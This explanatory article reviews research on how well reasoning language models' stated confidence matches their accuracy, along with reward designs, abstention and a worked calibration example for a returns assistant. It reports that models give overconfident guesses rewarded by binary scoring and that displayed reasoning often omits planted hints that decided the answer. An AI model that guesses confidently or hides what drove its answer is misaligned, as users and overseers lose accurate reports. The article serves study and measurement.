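On NonambigQA, the reasoning models were less accurate than the chat models but better calibrated, so higher accuracy can't fully explain their better calibration. On TriviaQA, the Qwen chat model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bins, while R1-Distill used a wider range. But R1-Distill also rarely stated a confidence below 55%, and an expected calibration error of about 0.2 on NonambigQA is still large.

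(The paper prints identical results for two of its reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on every set of questions. One set of figures is presumably a copying error, which puts up to six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.)

To find out what in the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at regular points in their chains of thought and asked for an answer and a confidence label. The reasoning models generally became better calibrated as they went on, but the chat models didn't. The researchers then edited R1-Distill's reasoning on TriviaQA. Removing the part where the model discussed its own confidence raised its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.042 to 0.063, while removing the parts where it considered other answers or backtracked raised it to 0.161. Writing out the case for a rival answer gives a model some evidence that it could be wrong.

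Chat models also became better calibrated when their prompts included three examples of such meandering reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

Michael and colleagues included large commercial models and built a test called LifeEval, in which the correct confidence is known. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers can then compare the stated probability on each question with the true one, which they get from American life tables.

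The correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models. Average expected calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, so the reasoning models' advantage was in judging how likely their guesses were to be right. They also gave finer estimates, choosing a multiple of 5% for 61.1% of their figures, compared with 91.4% for the chat models.

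The averages make the case for reasoning look stronger than it is. The chat group includes Claude Haiku 3 and a small Llama model, both from 2024, and Haiku's ECE of 0.267 raises the group's average. The group also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1, at 0.031, and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, at 0.124. GPT-4o, a chat model, scored 0.085, not much worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.063.

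LifeEval also suits reasoning models unusually well because a model that has learned roughly how mortality rises with age can calculate the probability, which isn't possible for most questions about single facts.

The most useful result for a user is that the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Across all 11 models, average confidence on the hardest version (within one year) was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest (within 20 years), confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but much less than accuracy does. The other question sets showed the same pattern, with underconfidence on school-level science and overconfidence on logic problems from the American law school admission test. The overall gap of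 nine points depends on the mix of questions, and a harder mix would have produced a larger gap.

### Does longer thinking make a model overconfident?

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic about reasoning models. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash model on five benchmarks. On the three harder ones, most of the confidence figures the models gave were between 85% and 100%, often even when the answer was wrong. Claude was the best calibrated of the four overall, and Gemini was the worst.

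The researchers also varied how much reasoning Claude and o3-mini did, using o3-mini's effort setting and matching thinking budgets for Claude. On GPQA's science questions, raising effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, accuracy barely rose, and ECE rose much more.

They then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy there is zero, so the ECE is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. More thinking raised that confidence by seven percentage points for o3-mini between low and high effort, and by two for Claude.

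Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a larger effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, removed the confidence label that scientists had attached to each, and asked the model to restore it, varying its thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens. A small budget raised accuracy from 41.7% to 45.0%, but at 768 tokens it fell to 35.7%. The model's overestimate of the scientists' confidence rose from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a similar task about what causes cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

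The model was estimating how sure climate scientists are about a statement and wasn't asked how sure it was of its own estimate, so this isn't quite calibration in the sense used so far. A model could misjudge the scientists' confidence and still judge its own well. The result suggests that longer reasoning can push a model towards stronger claims, but it is little evidence of whether a model is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

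*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) is the weakest of these studies. It argues that reasoning past some point makes models overconfident. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model, on 47 trick questions. It set four reasoning "budgets" through prompts that asked for anything from a direct answer to an exhaustive solution. Only 42% of all responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence figure. A larger Llama model was also tested, but only without reasoning.

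The paper's ECE figures can't be right, because the ECE can never be smaller than the overall difference between confidence and accuracy. Positive and negative gaps in different bins can cancel in the overall difference, but not in the ECE. Yet for direct answers, the paper reports an overall difference of 0.49 and an ECE of 0.044. If the differences are correct, they contradict the paper's title, because overconfidence fell from 49 points with direct answers to about 25 with the most reasoning, while accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.9%.

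### Why do the studies disagree?

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are better calibrated than chat models, while Mei and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are well calibrated and included no chat models. Both papers can be right, because a reasoning model can be overconfident but less so than a chat model, as the NonambigQA results show.

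The choice of questions explains much of the rest. Suppose a model states 92% confidence for every answer. On an easy test where it is right 95% of the time, its ECE is 0.03, which looks excellent. On a hard test where it is right 55% of the time, its ECE is 0.37. The easy test hides the model's failure to adjust its confidence to the difficulty of the questions. Mei and colleagues found nearly this pattern. Across their five benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini and close to −1 for R1 and o3-mini. Claude's was −0.69, so its confidence adjusted to difficulty at least somewhat. A low ECE on a test that a model has almost solved is no reason to trust its confidence on other tests.

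Task type also matters. Mei's group found that more reasoning effort improved calibration on the science questions in GPQA but worsened it on the factual questions in SimpleQA. Yoon and colleagues, however, saw calibration improve during reasoning on factual questions too. The two studies measured different things. Yoon's group tracked calibration over a chain of thought whose length the model determined, and calibration didn't reliably improve further when they forced the models to continue by adding "Wait". Mei's group raised the effort on questions whose answers the models hadn't learned. A plausible reading is that considering a few alternatives helps a model recognize uncertainty, while long reasoning about a fact it hasn't learned mostly produces arguments for its first guess.

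The way researchers set the reasoning budget does not explain the conflict. Only Hiremath and Hiremath relied on asking for more reasoning in the prompt, which is a poor substitute for a model's own effort control. Mei's and Lacombe's groups used the models' built-in controls (with estimated budgets for Claude) and still found that confidence rose faster than accuracy.

This makes accuracy on the deployer's own questions the main thing to measure when raising the effort level. If accuracy improves, the confidence figures will probably become more reliable too, but if it stays flat, the extra thinking may only make wrong answers sound more certain.

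### Why training rewards a confident guess

In the basic form of training described at the start, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average, however small $p$ is. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether the stated confidence was 99% or 20%.

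Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by having the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracting the Brier term from the reward. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns $1 - (1-q)^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

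$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form shows both properties that the researchers wanted. The term $(q-p)^2$ penalizes any stated confidence $q$ that differs from the true probability $p$, so the model does best by stating $p$. The average reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model still gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

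If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% confidence and about 0.24 for stating 95%. Under the old reward, the average is 0.6 in both cases, so training does not discourage the model from stating 95%.

Each term is necessary. If the reward were the Brier term alone, a model could give an obviously wrong answer at 0% confidence and earn a perfect score. Not every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities can replace the Brier term. The logarithmic score is one such rule, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest attempt at a question with a 50% chance of success would average 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer given at 0% would earn 0. An honest attempt would score higher only if its chance of success were above about 65%, so the model could do better on harder questions by being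 wrong on purpose.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward of $2q - q^2$ for right answers and $-q^2$ for wrong ones. This is the same rule, since $1-(1-q)^2$ equals $2q - q^2$. In the paper's experiment, training with this reward lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's mistakes made with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

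### How far can better rewards go?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training that rewards only correctness. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary training.

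On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.40 before any training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. Ordinary training therefore made the model's confidence less reliable on tasks it hadn't practised. RLCR more than halved that error, but the model's stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 points, which is too much to rely on.

Prompting improved calibration much less than training did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing such an analysis.

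Two papers from 2026 try to improve on RLCR. The first, *CALIBER*, has the model state its confidence twice, once before it starts thinking and once after it has answered. Finlay and colleagues argue that the two figures should have different targets. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target before thinking is 75% for all eight, because the outcome of each attempt is still unknown. After the model answers, the target is 100% for the six right answers and 0% for the two wrong ones. When the researchers swapped the two targets, the larger model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143.

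The second figure differed only slightly from the first, even though the smaller model then had the finished answer and all the reasoning available. On questions unlike the training problems, it raised its confidence by about five points on average when its answer was right and lowered it by less than four when the answer was wrong.

The other paper, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), starts from a flaw in how reinforcement learning explores. It found that before any calibration training, three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes, so a model that almost never writes "30%" almost never learns that "30%" would have earned more. The paper proves that training's push towards or away from a confidence value shrinks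 in proportion as the model uses that value less often.

RLCR only partly fixes this problem. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had learned to lower its usual high confidence slightly, but it still didn't distinguish the hard problems from the easier ones.

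Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on worked examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a new confidence figure halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% (if the answer is right) or 0% (if it is wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 60%, so the right answers get 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples for every confidence value, so that the model also gets used to writing low figures. The model learns to copy the reasoning only from right answers.

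The table gives the ECE for each approach. "Newer method" means CALIBER in the rows for Finlay's models, and CalibSFT followed by RLCR in the rows for Wang's models.

| Model and test | Ordinary training | RLCR | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, 7B: HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | |
| Damani, 7B: six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | |
| Finlay, 7B: mathematics | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| Finlay, 30B: mathematics | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
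| Finlay, 30B: GPQA | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| Finlay, 30B: SimpleQA | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |
| Wang, 8B: mathematics | 0.315 | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| Wang, 8B: eight general sets | 0.515 | 0.312 | 0.182 |

Finlay's and Wang's models trained on mathematics, so the GPQA, SimpleQA and general rows show how well what they learned carries over to other questions. It carries over in part, best on GPQA and worst on SimpleQA, where the 30B model is right about 5% of the time and its confidence still differs from its accuracy by 40 points on average after CALIBER training. Finlay's mathematics figures are probably a little too favorable, because the researchers used the same problems to choose the best version of each model.

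A lower ECE didn't always come with a higher AUROC. Without any reinforcement learning, CalibSFT nearly halved ECE on the general sets, from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model's stated confidence became lower and more realistic on average, but slightly less useful for telling wrong answers from right ones. Adding RLCR raised AUROC to 0.713. Wang and colleagues combined CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods, and it improved both measures for all five, while average accuracy rose slightly.

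These experiments are strong evidence that the reward causes much of the overconfidence, since changing it changes the confidence so much. But Qwen2.5-7B was already overconfident before it was trained with any of these rewards. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.53, worse than after ordinary training, which made it right more often. Every model in the table also has 30 billion parameters or fewer.

### What does this mean for newer models?

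The newest commercial models in these comparisons are o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. On LifeEval, their ECEs were 0.029, 0.025 and 0.063 respectively. These are good scores, but the test favours models that can calculate. Sonnet 4 did worse than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.040. Sonnet 4 had become underconfident, stating 49.8% confidence on average when its actual chance of being right was 54.0%.

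None of these figures is a reliable guide to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Current models are right more often, which by itself lowers ECE on any given benchmark, and their developers may have changed the rewards. The hard-easy effect is still a reason for caution, because people give stronger models harder work, and overconfidence has been worst on tasks at the limit of a model's ability.

With adaptive thinking, a current model may state 90% confidence after long reasoning on one question and after no reasoning on the next, a complication that didn't arise in the 2025 studies. If Yoon and colleagues are right that considering alternatives is what improves calibration, those two figures don't deserve the same trust. A deployer who records the number of reasoning tokens with each answer can check this.

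Rewording the request for a confidence estimate is unlikely to help much. Mei and colleagues tried four ways of asking, including step-by-step prompts and a request for several candidate answers, and found little difference in calibration. They had more success when a fresh copy of the model checked the first copy's reasoning for flaws. This made R1 and o3-mini less overconfident, especially on SimpleQA, but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, so a second look doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence.

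Counting correct decisions is the dependable way to find out how often a model is right when it states 95% confidence. The shop with the returns assistant could ask it for a probability with each decision on the 200 settled messages. If the assistant states 95% on 120 of them and staff agree with 96 of those decisions, it is right about 80% of the time when it states 95% on this shop's messages, give or take seven points. The shop should count late claims for faulty goods separately from routine returns, because the assistant could state 95% for both while being right on nearly all the routine returns and only half of the late claims.

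## How can users get a better estimate of whether an answer is right?

The most reliable way to tell whether an answer is right is to check it against something outside the model, such as a source, a calculation or a test. When no such check exists, a good substitute is to run the request twice, ask for a confidence figure each time, and combine the figures with whether the two answers agree. In tests on open reasoning models, this two-run method separated right answers from wrong ones better than eight runs judged by confidence alone or agreement alone. Users can't treat any of these scores as the probability that an answer is right until someone has compared the scores with results on cases where the right answer is known.

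| Signal | What the user does | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Asks for a probability along with the answer | A few tokens |
| Second review | Gives the question and the answer to a fresh conversation and asks how likely the answer is to be right | One more request, usually with new reasoning |
| Sampling agreement | Sends the same request several times in separate conversations and counts matching answers | One full request per run |
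| Token probabilities | Has the interface return the probability of each token in the answer | Almost none, where the provider offers them |
| Outside check | Looks the claim up, runs the code or redoes the sum | From almost nothing for a calculator to minutes of a person's time |

In the earlier cost example, a request with 6,000 reasoning tokens cost 26 cents in output. Two runs would cost 52 cents and eight would cost $2.08. Users can send the runs at the same time, so the wait needn't grow much.

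### Asking for a figure, and asking again

A model can give a confidence figure in the same call as its answer, so signals that need extra calls are worth using only if they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared three signals on trivia questions. Each model first gave an answer and a confidence figure. A second call then judged that answer, and three further calls answered the question again. The table shows each signal's AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

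| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further runs | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

The sample is very small. Each model answered 99 usable questions, of which DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet eight. Each of DeepSeek's mistakes accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so one confident mistake can move it by as much as 0.11. The differences among the first, second and fourth rows could easily be chance. The weak result for agreement is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both models.

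The second call also made DeepSeek underconfident, giving an average probability of 77.6% to answers that were right 90.9% of the time. A second review may still point out a specific flaw that a person can check, but its confidence figure isn't reliably better than the first. This fits the mixed results Mei and colleagues had with fresh copies of a model.

The wording of the confidence question also affects the estimate. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same fixed answers using two other wordings with the same meaning, between 4% and 9% of the confidence figures crossed the 80% line. An application that sends every answer below 80% to a person would therefore treat some answers differently just because someone had reworded the question. It's best to choose one wording and keep it.

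### Agreement across repeated runs

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ran a much larger comparison. They gave three open reasoning models 17 sets of questions, most with hundreds of questions each, and sampled ten answers to each question. For stated confidence, they averaged the figures from the runs that gave the most common answer. For the combined score, they took the average of that figure and the agreement:

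$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{agreement} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average stated confidence}$$

If two runs both answer "refund" at 90% and 80% confidence, the agreement is 1, the average confidence is 0.85 and the score is 0.925. If one run answers "refund" at 90% and the other "refuse" at 80%, the agreement is 0.5, and the score is 0.70 or 0.65, depending on which answer a coin toss selects.

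| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence over two runs gave better estimates than either signal alone over eight runs, in all three groups of subjects. Going from two runs to eight added only about two points outside mathematics. The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as both signals counted. Agreement from two runs is weak by itself because it can only be 50% or 100%, which leaves most answers tied, and stated confidence breaks those ties.

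Combining the signals helps more in some subjects than in others. On law questions, the score from two runs reached only 0.654, so a wrong answer would still outrank a right one about a third of the time. Del and colleagues also tried having the model read the full reasoning trace and judge the answer in a separate pass. This did about as well as asking for a confidence figure, but required another round of reasoning.

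Meyer's group found no reliable benefit from combining the signals, but this is weak evidence against Del's result. Stated confidence was already above 0.93 on the trivia questions, which left little to gain, and eight or nine mistakes are too few to detect a small improvement. Del's group used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, so a deployer with a larger model should test whether the second run helps before paying for it on every request.

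Counting agreement requires answers that a program can compare. The shop with the returns assistant could compare the "decision" field across runs and ignore the wording of the message. Essays and research reports have no such field, so someone would have to choose which claims to compare.

### Why do repeated runs repeat a mistake?

Repeated runs show how much a model's answer varies, and a wrong answer need not vary. Suppose a model makes a careless slip in 10% of its runs on a question. The chance that three further runs all make the same slip is at most $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. If the model has instead learned a false fact and gives it 95% of the time, the chance that three further runs repeat it is

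$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

Separate runs share the same training, prompt and gaps in knowledge, so they can repeat the same mistake. In Meyer's study, all three further runs repeated four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of each kind of mistake. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different wrong dates. Comparing the answers would have exposed those guesses. They also asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but it answered 2 or 3 every time, so a majority vote would have selected a wrong number.

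The same thing can happen with a misleading prompt. If the shop's policy document gives an outdated limit of 14 days, every run will probably refuse a return on day 20. High agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but disagreement is still a good reason to check.

### Token probabilities

The probability that a model gives to the tokens of its answer is a much worse measure of confidence when the model reasons first. The model has usually reached a conclusion in its reasoning before it writes the answer, and the final tokens mostly repeat it. If the reasoning ends with "so the length is 3 inches", the model will give the "3" in its answer a probability close to 1, even if that length is wrong.

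In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared four models with and without step-by-step reasoning on four sets of questions about images. Reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in 13 of the 16 comparisons but improved the calibration of agreement across ten runs in all 16. For InternVL3-9B on visual mathematics problems, the expected calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200 for token probabilities and fell from 0.179 to 0.125 for agreement.

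To test the explanation, the researchers took 3,900 questions on which one Qwen model's reasoning mentioned the final answer. They masked each mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They then scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Masking the mentions raised the score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model reached without reasoning. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. The mentions of the answer therefore caused much of the drop in score when the model reasoned.

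Agreement improved, but on the hardest set of questions it was still off by 28 to 54 percentage points on average. On a test of recognizing pet breeds, reasoning made agreement better calibrated but worse at ranking one Qwen model's answers. All the models were open, with at most 32 billion parameters, and a prompt induced the reasoning in the 16 pairs. But Welch and colleagues found a similar loss of ranking quality in a Qwen model trained to reason, on three of the four sets.

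Users of the largest commercial models may not be able to see token probabilities, since OpenAI's GPT-6 interface doesn't return them while reasoning is on. A developer could get them from GPT-6.1 Terra by setting its effort to "none", but they would apply to an answer written without reasoning, which may differ from the one the model gives with reasoning on.

### Checks from outside the model

An outside check can catch mistakes that agreement between answers misses, because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. For example, a one-line program counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly every time. Users can check code by running tests, and a factual claim by searching for a source and reading it to see whether it supports the claim.

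Search produced the largest gain of any method here. In the test by Lacombe and colleagues on climate scientists' confidence labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% of the labels right by reasoning alone and 89.3% with search. But the labels appear in published reports, so a search could find the original sentence with its label. The gain therefore shows how much better it is to look up an answer than to recall it, but doesn't show that search improves a model's judgement on questions that published work hasn't settled.

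Kalai and colleagues point out that training with right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a model for guessing when its search finds nothing useful. Requiring the model to link each claim to a source makes such guesses easier to spot, provided someone opens the links.

A check can catch only the mistakes it tests for. The shop's software can calculate the number of days since delivery and compare the refund with the price paid, which removes two kinds of mistake with almost no effort, but it can't determine whether a kettle is faulty. The software should also record the result of each check, because a model's statement that it ran a check could be wrong.

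### Do reasoning models decline when they should?

Sometimes the right response is to give no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give their dog when the dose is 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. A response counts as abstention if it declines to answer, points out the problem or expresses uncertainty.

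Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining, or declining to answer, when a question was unanswerable. The researchers compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, and the drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where such models are strongest. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Changing o1's effort setting had mixed results.

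The reasoning traces often included doubts that the final answers omitted. In other cases, the model invented the missing detail and used it to solve the problem. One would expect both behaviors from training on problems that always have an answer, because replying "the weight is missing" never earns a reward.

An update from September 2026 points the same way. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested open reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Every model did worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others, although the prompt warned that information might be missing. In four of the six families, the chat version showed the opposite pattern. (Part of this contrast may come from reasoning models being better at the answerable questions.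 AbstentionBench's direct comparison doesn't have that problem.)

The models tended to identify the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept reasoning. People in the same study spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and they identified the unanswerable ones more reliably than the models did. Their task was easier, though, because they had seen examples and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

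Developers can probably fix much of this. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward that penalized them for reasoning further once they had established whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports a fix after only ten steps of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The training didn't change the model's internal signal that a premise was missing, so it changed how the model used that signal.

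A user can't retrain the model but can change the prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both chat and reasoning models, with little increase in needless refusals. For the returns assistant, it would be safer still for the software to check that the order record contains a delivery date before the model sees the request.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

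A question can also have an answer that the model doesn't know. Whether it should guess depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one scores $-c$ and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering scores on average

$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above 0 when $p(1+c) > c$, so answering is worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a mistake equals the gain from a right answer, the threshold is 0.5. If the penalty is nine times the gain, it is 0.9. When $c$ is 0, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making.

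Kalai and colleagues' central complaint is that most AI benchmarks fit that last case. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so developers who compete on these scores have a reason to keep the guessing. The argument proves that this incentive exists, but not how much of today's guessing it causes.

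They propose stating the confidence threshold $t$ in the question and penalizing each mistake by $t/(1-t)$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the same rule and warns that an incentive doesn't give the model an accurate estimate of its chances of being right.

Models are bad at following stated thresholds. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions when given only the threshold rule. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the offered phrase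 rather than the threshold. According to Moon, four frontier models tested by Kalai's group abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they scored worse than if they had never answered.

Having software apply the threshold for abstaining to the model's stated confidence works better than putting the threshold in the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 and above for wrong answers. Every model's score improved, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode went from −0.610 to −0.033. But all ten scores stayed below zero, so abstaining every time would have scored higher. The models' stated confidence was too high for the rule to work properly and needed correcting first.

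### How to correct confidence on past cases

The returns assistant can show how. The shop has 200 settled messages for testing and another 200 put aside.

1. Run the assistant on the first 200 with the model, prompt and effort level that customers will get. Record a confidence score for each decision, either the stated figure or the combined score from two runs.
2. Recheck the apparent mistakes, starting with the most confident. In Meyer's study, the automatic marking initially counted 14 of DeepSeek's answers as wrong. Four of them were right and one was disputed. A wrong label on a confident right answer looks exactly like overconfidence.
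3. Sort the decisions into a few broad bands by score, and find the share that was right in each band.
4. If a higher band turns out less accurate than the one below it, merge the two. The difference is probably chance.
5. Use the share in each band as the corrected confidence for new messages.

Suppose the results look like this.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Corrected confidence |
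|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 120 | 96 | 80% | 80% |
| 80 to 94% | 50 | 34 | 68% | 69% |
| Below 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 69% |

The lower two bands are out of order, so the shop merges them into one band with 55 right answers out of 80, or 69%. Isotonic regression, a statistical method, does this merging automatically. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists it among the classical corrections, along with Platt scaling. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve and is often the safer choice when there are few cases.

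The shop can now apply the threshold, counting each message passed to staff as an abstention. If a wrong decision costs three times what a right one saves, the threshold is 75%, and the assistant should decide only the messages in the top band. On these 200 messages, that scores 96 − 3 × 24 = 24, compared with 4 for deciding everything. If a wrong decision costs nine times what a right one saves, the threshold is 90%, and staff should handle every message. At that threshold, without the correction, the software would have let through all 120 decisions with a stated confidence of 95%, scoring 96 − 9 × 24 = −120.

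If passing on a message costs $a$ in staff time, the threshold drops to $(c-a)/(1+c)$. With $c = 9$ and $a = 0.5$, it is 85%, which the top band still doesn't reach at 80%. That 80% is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the true figure could be below even a 75% threshold. When mistakes are serious, the shop should use the lower end of the range, about 73%.

The correction can't reveal differences that the original score doesn't reflect, so the shop should correct late claims separately from routine returns once it has enough late claims. Agreement needs correcting too. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that agreement tracks accuracy across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but warns that it isn't the probability that an answer is right.

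Finally, the shop should test the bands and the threshold once on the 200 messages put aside. It should repeat the whole procedure when the model, the prompt, the effort level or the mix of messages changes. Moon corrected small models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another set. At a threshold of 75%, this scored worse than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain".

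## Does the displayed reasoning show how the answer was reached?

The displayed reasoning only partly shows how the answer was reached. The displayed text is usually a summary, and even the full reasoning trace can leave out something that decided the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted misleading hints in questions for 12 open reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, it was acknowledged in the trace about 70% of the time. Traces are more informative when a problem is too hard to solve without written working.

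There are three separate questions here: whether the summary matches the trace, whether the trace includes what caused the answer, and whether a sound trace means the answer is right. Suppose a customer asks a shop's returns assistant to take back a lamp after 40 days and says a member of staff has already agreed. The assistant accepts the return, and the displayed summary of its reasoning mentions only a holiday extension in the returns policy. Perhaps the assistant discussed the customer's remark at length in the trace, and the summary left it out. Perhaps the remark decided the outcome but never appeared in the trace. Or perhaps the summary and trace both accurately show how the assistant decided, but the decision is wrong because the shop ended the extension last month.

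### The hint test

Faithfulness is the degree to which displayed reasoning reports what in fact produced the answer. Researchers rarely know what produced an answer, so they plant a cause themselves. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern for reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
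3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

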